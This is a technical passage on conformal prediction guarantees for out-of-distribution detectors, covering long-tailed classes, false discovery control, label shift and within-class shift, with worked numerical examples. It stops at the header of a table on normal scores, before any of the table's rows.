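Clustering still leaves out the rarest classes, and some collections consist mostly of such classes. In Pl@ntNet-300K, an image collection covering 1,081 plant species, a few species have thousands of training images and many have only a handful. Such data are called *long-tailed*. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports that a single threshold targeting 90% coverage left 421 of these species below 50%. Separate thresholds for each species left none below 50%, but the average prediction set then contained 780 species.

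Their method, Interp-Q, takes a weighted average of the two thresholds:

t_c = τ × (threshold of class c) + (1 − τ) × (pooled threshold)

The weight τ is between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, each class uses its own threshold and the sets contain 780 species on average. Lowering τ to 0.99 reduces the average to 7.6, because the classifier gives many rare species probabilities close to zero and even a slightly higher threshold excludes them from most sets.

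The overall false alarm rate is at most 2α, but no individual class has a guarantee. The overall bound holds because a score below the average of two thresholds must be below at least one of them, and a score falls below each threshold with probability at most α. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon construct a case where the rate comes close to 2α, but on real data it stayed near α.

For classes too small to have a threshold, Interp-Q uses the lowest possible score, which is zero for a softmax probability. The maximum logit and the negative distance to a class mean have no lowest value, so the detector's designer would have to choose one arbitrarily.

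A second version, called Fuzzy, computes a weighted quantile for each class in which examples from similar classes count more. It treats classes as similar if they are about equally common, assuming that such classes have similar scores. It then uses a separate set of validation examples to adjust the level for all classes together, which restores the overall limit to α. In the paper's tests, Fuzzy did no better than Interp-Q.

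### Changing the scores instead of the thresholds

Other methods for long-tailed data keep one threshold and change the scores. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon also tried dividing each class's softmax probability by its frequency. On Pl@ntNet-300K, this reduced the number of species with coverage below 50% from 421 to 180, but increased the average set size from 1.6 to 2.6 labels. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, penalise a common class when the classifier ranks it low for an image. This excludes common classes more often, so the shared threshold can be more lenient for rare ones. Both methods guarantee only the overall rate.

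On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a variant of Liu and colleagues' method reduced the average gap between each class's coverage and the 90% target from 19.0 to 15.9 percentage points. Much of the remaining gap may be measurement noise, because their two long-tailed ImageNet test sets average only about 2.5 and 8.4 images per class. Even if every class's true coverage were exactly 90%, the average measured gap would be about 16 points with two test images per class and 9 points with eight.

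*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) trains the classifier with a separate penalty for each class whose prediction sets are too large. A better classifier can make the thresholds more useful, but a guarantee for a class still requires validation examples of that class.

These methods aim for small prediction sets, and none of them tests how many OOD inputs a detector would accept. Work on OOD detection can also overlook rare classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) sets a single threshold for all classes to catch 95% of the OOD test images, which does not limit the false alarm rate for any ID class.

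### Classes with no validation examples

On Pl@ntNet-300K, the median species has three held-out images, and some classes in such collections have none. Octadion and colleagues predict thresholds for these classes from properties of the classifier. The last layer of a typical network has a list of weights for each class, and classes with similar weights are easy to confuse. They use such properties and class frequency to predict how far a class's threshold should lie from the pooled one. They fit the predictor on classes that have validation data, then apply only about a tenth of the predicted adjustment.

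In a test on 300 ImageNet classes whose validation examples had been removed, the method raised the coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points at the same average set size (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). Interp-Q and the clustered method gave no improvement. Applying the full predicted adjustment was much worse than applying a tenth of it, because a single badly wrong prediction can make the worst class's coverage very low.

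The removed classes had plenty of training images, so the classifier's weights for them were better than they would be for truly rare classes. When Octadion and colleagues distorted the weights to resemble those of rare plant species, the improvement disappeared. Their overall guarantee covers only the classes with validation data, and no method can guarantee a rate for an individual class without validation data. They suggest seeking guarantees for groups of classes with similar weights instead. Setting one threshold per group, a simple version of this approach, raised the worst class's coverage by 5.4 points, which was indistinguishable in the experiment from the 5.8-point gain with their own method.

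## What does a fixed acceptance rate say about out-of-distribution inputs?

The guarantees so far limit how often a detector rejects ID inputs, but not how often it accepts OOD inputs, because the quantile calculation uses only ID scores. If the score is random noise, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of OOD inputs. A real score can rank inputs worse than noise. Novello and colleagues tested a score called RankFeat on a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes, and it rated images from the less similar OOD sets as more familiar than ID images about 61% of the time.

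Magesh and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate, the share of OOD inputs rejected, without some prior information about the outliers. They give an example with two independent scores, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs. A detector adds the scores and rejects any input whose sum falls in the lowest 5% for ID inputs. If one score averages 1 lower for outliers and the other 1 higher, the sum has the same distribution for outliers as for ID inputs, so the detector rejects only 5% of the outliers. Testing the scores separately, and rejecting an input if either score falls in its lowest 2.5% for ID inputs, would reject about 17% of them. But if both scores average 1 lower for outliers, the sum rejects 41% and the separate tests only 31%, so the better choice depends on outliers that the designer has not seen.

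*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that OOD detection is impossible to learn in several settings and gives conditions under which it becomes possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is often still learnable in a weaker sense, where the amount of data required depends on the unknown distributions, so a designer cannot calculate it in advance.

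Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, study detectors that compare an image with text descriptions of the known classes. They call outliers "hard" if their average score is close to or above the ID average, and conclude that no threshold that retains ID data can reliably reject them. Their proof does not establish this, because it gives only minimum acceptance rates for the two kinds of input, and the actual rates can be far apart. If all ID scores lay between 0.295 and 0.305 and all outlier scores between 0.275 and 0.285, the averages would differ by only about 0.02, but a threshold of 0.29 would separate them perfectly. Detection depends on how much the two distributions overlap, which the averages do not determine.

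### Three scores with the same acceptance rate

A simulation by Guan and Tibshirani shows how much detection can vary at a fixed acceptance rate. Each input has ten features. The two known classes differ only in the first feature, which averages 0 in class 1 and 3 in class 2. The outliers look like class 1 except that their second feature averages 3 instead of 0. The test data contain 500 inputs from each class and 500 outliers.

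Guan and Tibshirani compared three class-wise scores, each with the any-class rule and α = 5%:

| Score for class c | Class 1 inputs that pass their own test | Class 2 inputs that pass their own test | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density in class c, relative to all training data | 94% | 95% | 20% |
| Density in class c | 96% | 97% | 46% |
| Density in class c, relative to the test data (BCOPS) | 96% | 97% | 84% |

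The first score measures how typical an input is of one known class rather than the other. Only the first feature distinguishes the known classes, so the second feature, where the outliers differ, is of little use in computing the score. A score that ignored the second feature would reject outliers no more often than class 1 inputs, or about 5% of the time. The random forest that learned the score rejected outliers somewhat more often, perhaps because it also fit chance patterns in the other features.

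The second score measures how common such inputs are within the class. It responds to an unusual second feature, but ordinary variation in the other nine features masks much of this effect. Even if computed from the exact densities, this score would reject only about half of the outliers.

BCOPS, the method that Guan and Tibshirani propose, compares each class with the unlabelled test data:

1. Split the labelled data and the test inputs into two halves each.
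2. For each class, train a classifier to distinguish the first half of its labelled examples from the first half of the test inputs. Its output is the score for that class.
3. Compute p-values for the second half of the test inputs, using the second half of the labelled examples.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A third of the test inputs have a second feature near 3, while almost no labelled examples do. The classifier in step 2 therefore learns to use that feature, even though no test input is labelled as an outlier. The guarantee for each class still holds because the examples that set the threshold were not used to learn the score. No rule that accepts 95% of class 1 could reject more than 91% of these outliers, and BCOPS comes close to that limit.

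The ranking of the other two scores can change. Guan and Tibshirani trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested on all ten digits. BCOPS again detected the new digits best, but this time the score relative to the training data did better than the plain density. The features that separate the known digits from each other also helped to separate them from the new ones.

BCOPS also worked when outliers made up a smaller share of the test data. In a dataset of network connections, about 3.5% of the test inputs were attacks of types that did not appear in training. An ordinary random forest labelled more than half of these attacks as normal traffic. BCOPS rejected 97.3% of them, and more than 99.9% of the inputs from known classes passed the test for their own class. However, BCOPS needs a batch of test inputs that already contains outliers, and it learns to recognise only outliers like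 those in the batch.

### How many rejected inputs are really OOD?

When OOD inputs are rare, a detector can catch most of them and still reject more ID inputs than OOD inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector rejects 60% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it rejects 600 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and 4,950 of the 99,000 ID inputs. Only 10.8% of the 5,550 rejected inputs are OOD.

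In general, if ρ is the share of incoming inputs that are OOD and d is the detection rate, the share of rejected inputs that are OOD is:

ρd / (ρd + (1 − ρ)α)

With d = 60% and α = 5%, this gives:

| OOD share of incoming inputs | OOD share of rejected inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 92% |

The last row corresponds to a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. Such a test can make rejections look far more reliable than they will be in use. With 1% OOD inputs and a detection rate of 60%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.6% for half of the rejections to be correct. Lowering the threshold that far would also lower the detection rate.

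Of the 94,450 accepted inputs, only 400 (0.4%) are OOD, compared with 1% before filtering. This share is low mostly because outliers are rare, since even if the detector accepted everything, only 1% of accepted inputs would be OOD.

### Limiting false discoveries in a batch

Bates and colleagues give the example of a system that flags financial transactions for manual review. Each review costs money, so the company may care more about the share of flagged transactions that are normal than about the share of normal transactions that are flagged. The *false discovery rate* is the average of the first share over repeated batches, counting a batch with no flagged transactions as zero.

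The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below a target γ. For a batch of m inputs:

1. Compute a p-value for each input and sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most γk/m.
3. Reject the k inputs with the lowest p-values. If no k qualifies, reject nothing.

The threshold adapts to the batch. If many inputs have very low p-values, the procedure can use a higher cut-off, because a few false alarms will be a small share of the rejections. Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even though all the p-values depend on the same validation scores. This dependence makes Fisher's method unreliable, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid because the dependence is positive.

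The guarantee again holds on average over validation sets and batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops upper bounds on the share of false discoveries in an individual batch. For inputs that arrive one at a time, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) refers to online versions of the procedure.

Magesh and colleagues use a related procedure for a different purpose. They compute several scores for one input, turn each into a p-value, and reject the input if any p-value is low enough for its rank. This limits the probability of a false alarm for that input, so it does not solve the problem of rare outliers.

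Controlling false discoveries does not ensure that the detector finds anything, because a rule that never rejects has no false discoveries. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows how the size of the validation set can rule out detection. With 1,000 validation scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1001. For a batch of 1,000 inputs and a 10% target, step 2 then requires at least ten rejections. If the batch contains ten outliers that all score below every ID input, the procedure finds all ten. If it contains only five such outliers, the procedure finds them only when at least five ID inputs also score below the whole validation set by chance, and the average detection rate is 3.1%. A fixed 5% threshold would catch all five but also flag about 50 ID inputs.

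Hennhöfer and Preisach also find that two scores with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in detection rate under this procedure. When outliers are rare, only the lowest scores matter. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the target is for at most 10% of flagged inputs to be in-distribution, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.11%, even if the detector catches every outlier. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures performance at such strict thresholds.

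### Using labelled outliers

To limit missed detections, a designer needs some information about the outliers. The most direct source is a sample of them. The rank argument then works in reverse:

1. Sort the scores of n labelled outliers from highest to lowest.
2. For a target missed detection rate β, compute k = ⌊β(n + 1)⌋.
3. If k is at least 1, accept an input only if its score is above the k-th highest outlier score.

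A new outlier from the same population passes with probability at most β, on average. The same minimum sample sizes also apply. If a detector accepts only inputs that score higher than every one of 59 independent labelled outliers, the designer can be 95% confident that it accepts at most 5% of such outliers.

This threshold will usually differ from the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. If it is higher, no single threshold meets both targets, and the designer has to relax one of them or send inputs that score between the two thresholds to a human. The guarantee also covers only outliers like those in the sample, so a threshold set on pictures of textures may not reject pictures of unfamiliar animals.

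Labelled outliers can also improve the score without guaranteeing a limit on missed outliers. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe work by Liang and colleagues that uses labelled outliers to choose between detectors and weight the p-values while still controlling the false discovery rate.

### Which error does the corrected FPR95 bound?

Novello and colleagues propose a corrected FPR95 that accounts for the limited number of test images. They treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD test images, and correcting it does not guarantee a limit on missed detections.

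The correction raises the measured rate to an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ. Because the threshold depends on the OOD images, the bound has to hold for every possible threshold at once, so the correction uses the method of Bates and colleagues.

On the OpenOOD benchmark, the correction mostly added 2 to 3 percentage points at 99% confidence and 1.5 to 1.8 points at 95%. For example, on CIFAR-10 with the more similar OOD sets, the rate at 99% confidence rose from 34.5% to 36.7% for a nearest-neighbour score and from 53.6% to 55.8% for the maximum softmax probability. The correction cannot reverse the order of two detectors on the same ID and OOD images, because a higher measured rate never gets a lower bound. It does show that a lead of a fraction of a percentage point may be noise.

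The correction does not cover missed OOD images. The detector catches 95% of the OOD images in the benchmark by construction. Its detection rate may differ slightly on new images from the same sets and greatly on other kinds of OOD images.

### Using a known share of outliers

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) show in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* how to limit missed detections without labelling any outliers. Their example is a system that identifies insects in freshwater samples, including some from species it was not trained on. Biologists have a clean set of known species and an unlabelled set that also contains unknown ones. From experience, they may be able to estimate π, the share of unknown species in the second set.

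For any threshold t, let A₀(t) be the share of the clean set that the detector accepts, A_m(t) the share of the mixed set, and M(t) the missed detection rate. The mixed set consists of ID inputs and outliers, so:

A_m(t) = (1 − π)A₀(t) + πM(t)

Solving for the missed detection rate gives:

M(t) = (A_m(t) − (1 − π)A₀(t)) / π

If π is 10% and a threshold accepts 95% of the clean set and 87% of the mixed set, the estimated missed detection rate is (0.87 − 0.90 × 0.95)/0.10, or 15%. The method picks the lowest threshold for which this estimate is at most β.

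Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors when outliers are rare. With confidence 1 − δ, the missed detection rate is at most β + ε if both sets contain n examples, where:

n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

For δ = 5% and ε = 5 percentage points, the formula requires about 315,000 examples in each set when π = 10% and about 35 million when π = 1%. The formula is conservative. With a 95% target and far fewer examples, Liu and colleagues measured detection rates close to the target on three of six datasets from the UCI repository and on two image datasets. False alarm rates on the UCI datasets ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

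An upper bound on π is enough for the guarantee, as long as ID inputs are at least as likely as mixed ones to reach any given threshold. But a loose bound can raise the false alarm rate much more than the detection rate. When Liu and colleagues overestimated π by at most one percentage point, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

An example with a perfect detector shows why. If π is really 10% but the designer enters 11%, one in eleven of the supposed outliers (9%) is an ordinary ID input. To reject 95% of the supposed outliers, the method has to reject about 45% of all ID inputs, even though a lower threshold would catch every real outlier.

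The guarantee still holds if the share of outliers changes after deployment, as long as the outliers keep coming from the same distribution. A new insect species that resembles a known one more closely than the earlier unknown species did could pass at a rate far above β.

### Estimating the detection rate

Guan and Tibshirani estimate the share of outliers in the test batch instead of assuming it. They look for regions where a known class is common and assume that outliers never fall there. They then use the number of test inputs in such a region to estimate how many ID inputs the batch contains.

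Suppose a region contains 80% of all ID inputs, and 7,200 of 10,000 test inputs fall into it. The batch must then contain 7,200/0.8 = 9,000 ID inputs and 1,000 outliers. If the detector rejects 1,050 inputs and has a false alarm rate of 5%, about 450 of the rejections are false alarms. The other 600 are outliers, so the estimated detection rate is 60%. With several classes, Guan and Tibshirani use one region per class and solve for all the class proportions together. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the estimates matched the actual rates reasonably well.

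The estimated detection rate is too high if some outliers look like typical members of a known class, because the method counts these outliers, which are the hardest to detect, as known inputs. If 100 of the 7,200 inputs in the region were outliers, the batch would contain 1,125 outliers instead of 1,000, and the true detection rate would be about 54%.

The estimated detection rate also becomes unreliable when outliers are rare. If only 1% of the inputs are OOD, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate shifts the estimate by about 10 points. Even with 10,000 validation scores, the false alarm rate at a 5% target has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which corresponds to about 20 points in the estimated detection rate.

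### Who benefits from the most lenient class?

With per-class thresholds, the overall missed detection rate depends on the labels the classifier gives to outliers. Suppose a detector misses 20% of the outliers in each of nine predicted classes and 80% in the tenth. It misses 26% of all outliers if the classifier spreads them evenly over the ten classes, but 80% if the classifier puts them all in the tenth.

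An attacker can aim for a label with a low threshold. In the earlier example, the maximum-logit thresholds were 6 for "cat" and 10 for "truck", and the single threshold was 7.5. An attacker who wants the system to accept an altered photograph of a bookshelf could make the classifier label it "cat", because a logit of 6 is enough with per-class thresholds. The single threshold would require 7.5 for either label. The lowest threshold is not always the easiest target, because some labels may be harder to obtain than others.

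Classes with few validation examples are especially attractive to an attacker. If a class has too few examples to set a threshold, the attacker only has to get the classifier to assign its label to an input. Requiring the guarantee to hold with high confidence also makes the thresholds of other small classes more lenient. A designer could set a minimum threshold for all classes, but any class whose own threshold is below that minimum would lose its guarantee on false alarms.

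Liu and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not suit adversarial settings, because it assumes that outliers come from a fixed distribution. An attacker can keep changing an image until the detector accepts it, so a low missed detection rate on ordinary outliers does not limit the attacker's chance of success.

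## Does the guarantee survive a change in class proportions?

The false alarm guarantees so far assume that new ID inputs come from the same population as the validation data. Label shift breaks this assumption by changing the class proportions, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. During a pandemic, one disease becomes much more common, but its symptoms may stay the same.

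The any-class rule keeps its guarantee under label shift. A single threshold and predicted-class thresholds can lose theirs.

### One threshold for all classes

Let F_c(t) again be the share of class c that scores below the threshold t, and let w′_c be the class's new share of ID inputs. The new overall false alarm rate is:

Σ_c w′_c F_c(t)

The overall false alarm rate is an average of the class rates weighted by class proportions, so it can fall anywhere between the lowest and the highest class rate. If two classes have false alarm rates of 1% and 9%, the overall rate is 5% when they are equally common. It rises to 8.2% when the second class makes up 90% of the inputs.

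A designer who doesn't know the class rates can still limit the damage. If w_c is the old share of class c and the threshold had an overall rate of at most α, then:

Σ_c w′_c F_c(t) = Σ_c (w′_c/w_c) w_c F_c(t) ≤ α · max_c (w′_c/w_c)

With α = 5%, the rate therefore stays below 10% as long as no class more than doubles its share. In the example, the second class grows by a factor of 1.8, so the limit is 9%. Actual changes can be much smaller. In simulations by Guarrera and colleagues, the rate typically moved by about one percentage point.

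*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) tests a larger shift by predicting sets of labels for batches of five CIFAR images. The 2,000 calibration images were 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, but each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, methods that pooled the calibration images could miss their target coverage by a lot, while methods that calibrated each class separately met it.

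### Why the any-class rule keeps its bound

The any-class rule's bound for class c depends only on the test for that class, which compares an input of class c with validation examples of the same class. Label shift doesn't change the distribution of either, so the bound still holds:

P(reject | Y = c) ≤ α for every class c

Averaging over the new proportions gives the overall rate:

P(reject) = Σ_c w′_c P(reject | Y = c) ≤ α Σ_c w′_c = α

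The proof holds for any class proportions, and the designer doesn't need to know them. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) checked class-wise calibration under pure label shift and found coverage close to the target in every class they compared.

The bound is still an average over validation sets, so it assumes that the new proportions don't depend on which thresholds came out too high. An attacker could violate this assumption by finding a class whose threshold is too high and submitting only images of that class. The high-confidence guarantee for all classes at once covers this case, because if every class has a false alarm rate of at most α, so does every mix of classes, even one chosen after the thresholds are set.

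### Why predicted-class thresholds lose theirs

The images that a classifier labels "dog" are a mixture of real dogs and misclassified animals, and this mixture changes with the class proportions. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the detector rejects 4% of the cats labelled "cat", 0.4% of the dogs labelled "dog", and half of the misclassified animals. Label shift leaves these rates unchanged. With 9,000 cats and 1,000 dogs instead of equal numbers, the same thresholds give:

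| | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cats** | 324 of 8,100 rejected | 450 of 900 rejected | 774 of 9,000 (8.6%) |
| **Dogs** | 10 of 20 rejected | 4 of 980 rejected | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |
| **Total** | 334 of 8,120 (4.1%) | 454 of 1,880 (24%) | 788 of 10,000 (7.9%) |

The overall false alarm rate rises from 5% to 7.9%, and the rate among predicted dogs rises from 5% to 24%. Misclassified cats go from 9% of the predicted dogs to 48%.

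A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in one predicted class. If dogs make up 90% of the inputs instead, the overall rate falls to 2.1%, but the rate among predicted cats rises to 11.7%.

Label shift has no effect on these thresholds if misclassified inputs score like correctly classified ones with the same predicted label. Every true class within a predicted group then has the same false alarm rate, so changing the proportions of those classes doesn't change the group's rate.

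The effect on the overall rate is also small if the classifier makes few errors. Suppose it mislabels 10 of 1,000 cats and 10 of 1,000 dogs in the validation data. The thresholds reject at most 50 inputs from each predicted group, so they reject at most 50 correctly classified cats and 10 misclassified ones, or 6% of all cats. The same limit holds for dogs, so the overall rate is at most 6% under any mix.

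However, a low error rate doesn't keep the rejection rate low in every predicted group. If 9,900 of 10,000 inputs are cats and the rest are dogs, this classifier labels 99 of the cats and 99 of the dogs "dog". Half of the predicted dogs are then cats, so a detector that rejects half of the misclassified cats rejects at least 25% of the predicted dogs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas remark that label shift should hardly affect prediction sets when the classes are almost perfectly separable. The same isn't true of a detector with a single threshold, because even with a perfect classifier, one class can have a false alarm rate of 1% and another 9%.

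### New proportions and new classes together

After deployment, class proportions may change at the same time as outliers appear. Guan and Tibshirani describe this with a mixture model. Let f_c be the distribution of inputs in class c, ρ the share of incoming inputs that are OOD, and g the unknown distribution of the outliers. The new inputs then follow:

f_new(x) = (1 − ρ) Σ_c w′_c f_c(x) + ρ g(x)

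Only the class distributions f_c have to stay the same for the guarantee to hold. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, give the example of a diagnostic system in use when a new disease such as COVID-19 appears and the known diseases become more or less common.

The any-class rule's bound holds in this model too, since it concerns only ID inputs and doesn't involve ρ or g. *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (Han, Xu and Guan, 2024) proves a similar result for a method that learns from unlabelled test inputs, as BCOPS does, but doesn't split the data in two. Reusing the data weakens the proven limit from α to 2α. With α = 5% on three image collections, between 3.8% and 5.1% of ID inputs failed the test for their own class. The paper's main experiments added outliers or changed the proportions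 of known classes, but not both at once.

### Why outliers spoil the usual estimates

To correct a threshold for the new proportions, a designer has to estimate them, usually from unlabelled inputs. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two dominant approaches that work with an existing classifier.

One uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. In the example, it labels 90% of cats and 2% of dogs "cat". If it labels 81.2% of the new inputs "cat", the share of cats, w, satisfies:

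0.90w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.812

The solution is w = 90%, which is correct.

The other approach, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the proportions. It adjusts the classifier's probabilities to fit the guess, averages them over the new inputs to get a better guess, and repeats.

Both approaches divide all the inputs among the known classes. If 1,000 foxes join the 9,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and the classifier labels every fox "dog", the share labelled "cat" falls to 73.8%. The equation then gives 81.6% cats and 18.4% dogs, although dogs still make up 10% of the ID inputs.

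Adding an "unknown" class to the equations doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Any share of the known inputs can be counted as part of the unknown class without changing the overall distribution of inputs, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two descriptions. For example, a population of 90% familiar animals and 10% foxes looks exactly like one with 45% familiar animals and 55% unknown ones, if nine of every eleven unknown animals look just like familiar ones and the other two are foxes.

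### Regions without outliers

Guan and Tibshirani get around this with the same regions, assumed free of outliers, that they use to estimate the detection rate. By default, the region S_l for a known class l holds about 80% of that class's examples. If no outliers fall in these regions, then:

P_new(S_l) = Σ_c v_c P(S_l | Y = c), where v_c = (1 − ρ)w′_c

The labelled data give the probabilities on the right, and the unlabelled data give those on the left. K regions give K equations for the K unknown shares v_c. The shares can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the share of outliers.

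Suppose the cat region contains 80% of cats and 1% of dogs, and the dog region contains 80% of dogs and 5% of cats. If 7,210 of the 11,000 new inputs fall in the cat region and 1,250 in the dog region, the numbers of cats (C) and dogs (D) satisfy:

- 0.80C + 0.01D = 7,210
- 0.05C + 0.80D = 1,250

The solution is 9,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, which leaves 1,000 outliers. But if 200 of the foxes also fall in the dog region, the method estimates about 1,250 dogs and only 750 outliers.

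Garg and colleagues prove that, when all the classes are present, the proportions can be determined only if some region is free of outliers, but that the existence of such a region isn't enough. Two candidate regions can give different proportions, and it may be impossible to tell from the data which one is free of outliers. One sufficient condition is that outliers never resemble any known input. Another is that some outlier-free region includes inputs from every known class, and each possible input there belongs to only one of those classes.

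Liu, Liu and colleagues object that such conditions are hard to enforce and fail for many common distributions, such as normal distributions, which overlap everywhere. They instead assume that the log ratio of any two class densities, including that of the unknown class, is a linear function of chosen features. This allows overlap, but it's an assumption about unlabelled outliers.

### Reweighting the validation data

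Given the new proportions, a designer can keep one threshold and make validation examples from growing classes count more. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this for prediction sets. Each example of class c gets the weight u_c = w′_c/w_c. For a detector with a single score, the weighted p-value for a candidate class c is:

p_c(x) = (u_c + total weight of validation examples with a score ≤ s(x)) / (u_c + total weight of all validation examples)

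The detector rejects x if the p-value is at most α for every class. The class with the largest weight always has the largest p-value, so it's enough to check that class.

In the example with false alarm rates of 1% and 9%, the second class grows from 50% to 90% of the data, so the first class gets a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1.8. Of the total weight, 8.2% lies below the old threshold, so the method lowers the threshold until only about 5% does. The same weights can correct predicted-class thresholds if the designer applies them within each predicted group.

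The guarantee holds for any sample size if the weights are exactly right. For estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove it only as the amount of data used to estimate them grows without limit. They also require that every class in the new data appear in the old data, and that the confusion matrix be invertible if the estimate uses it. In a test on wine ratings, they changed the proportions of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage with estimated weights was slightly worse than with the true weights, but much better than without a correction.

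If the class proportions are estimated wrongly, the true false alarm rate is at most the target multiplied by the largest factor by which the estimate understates any class's share. In the fox example, the designer estimates 81.6% cats instead of 90%, so a threshold that meets a 5% target for the estimated mix has a true rate of at most 5.5%. In the 1% and 9% example, a designer who wrongly assumed equal proportions would get a true rate of 8.2%.

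Weights estimated from small samples can break the guarantee even when the estimates are right on average. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, found that coverage fell well below a 90% target when they estimated the weights from 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples. They instead compute a region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, and use the most lenient threshold that any weights in the region would give. The true label is then missing from the prediction set with probability at most α + δ. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) had already used confidence intervals for the weights, and Li and colleagues prove that their own intervals are never wider.

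This method still assumes exact label shift with no new classes. If outliers are present, the confusion-matrix equations no longer hold, and the region may exclude the true weights no matter how much data the designer collects.

| | One threshold, reweighted | Any-class rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | The new class proportions | No proportions, but enough validation examples of every class |
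| What the guarantee covers | The overall false alarm rate for those proportions | Each true class, and so every mix |
| If the estimated proportions are wrong | The guarantee can fail | No effect |
| If outliers appear | The estimate can be biased | No effect on the guarantee for ID inputs |

Reweighting makes better use of a small validation set because it doesn't divide the examples by class. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared it with class-wise calibration in simulations with three classes whose proportions had shifted. With about 350 calibration examples, the two methods gave prediction sets of similar size, even though reweighting used the true proportions. With about 100, class-wise calibration gave larger sets. Every set had to include the most likely label, so the comparison doesn't show how many OOD inputs either method would reject.

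### Splitting, merging and relabelling classes

The way the designer defines the classes determines whether a change counts as label shift. If cats and dogs are merged into "pet" with one threshold, a rise in the share of cats becomes a within-class shift, and the guarantee for pets no longer covers it. The designer can avoid this by showing users the label "pet" but testing inputs against cats and dogs separately. The any-class rule then rejects at most α of all pets, whatever the mix of cats and dogs.

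Splitting a class creates the opposite problem, because a limit that holds for dogs overall may not hold for each breed. To guarantee a limit for each breed, the designer has to label the validation dogs by breed and compute a separate quantile for each. The classifier doesn't need retraining, because all breeds can share the "dog" score.

Renaming a class doesn't affect the guarantee, but moving some of its members to another class can. If the designer decides that wolfdogs count as wolves instead of dogs, the guarantee from the old thresholds still holds for the classes as originally defined, but not necessarily for the new ones. The designer has to relabel the wolfdogs in the validation set and recompute the thresholds for both classes.

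A former outlier class, such as foxes, can also become a known class, which then needs its own validation examples and test. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, those classes keep their guarantees under the any-class rule, because an extra test can only turn rejections into acceptances. For the same reason, the rule may accept more of the remaining outliers.

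## What happens when the inputs within a class change?

A detector's threshold for trucks is a quantile of the scores that trucks received in the validation set. If a new camera lowers the scores of trucks, more of them fall below that threshold. New lighting, an unfamiliar writing style or a new group of users can have the same effect. The any-class rule withstands label shift only because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so it doesn't protect against these changes. More validation images from the old camera don't help, because they only make the estimate of the old quantile more precise.

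### How far the false alarm rate can move

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Let P_c be the old distribution of the score s_c for inputs of class c, and Q_c the new one. "The score is below t" is one such event, so for every threshold t:

|Q_c(s_c < t) − P_c(s_c < t)| ≤ TV(P_c, Q_c)

The class's acceptance rate therefore changes by at most the total variation distance. The any-class rule rejects an input of class c only if it fails the test for c, so on average over validation sets:

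P_new(reject | Y = c) ≤ α + TV(P_c, Q_c)

If the two distributions differ by 4 percentage points, a 5% target becomes a limit of 9%.

The limit is often loose, because the false alarm rate changes only when scores cross the threshold. Suppose a sharper lens raises the score of every truck that already passed and leaves the other scores unchanged. The total variation distance can be as large as 95%, while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. Lee and colleagues' bound for groups of boxes is tighter because it depends only on how much more often new inputs get low scores.

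### Normal scores at a 5% target

Suppose a class's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A target false alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at −1.645. If the mean then moves by m and the standard deviation becomes σ, the false alarm rate is Φ((−1.645 − m)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Change in the class's scores | False alarm rate | TV | Limit from the bound |
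|---|---|---|---|
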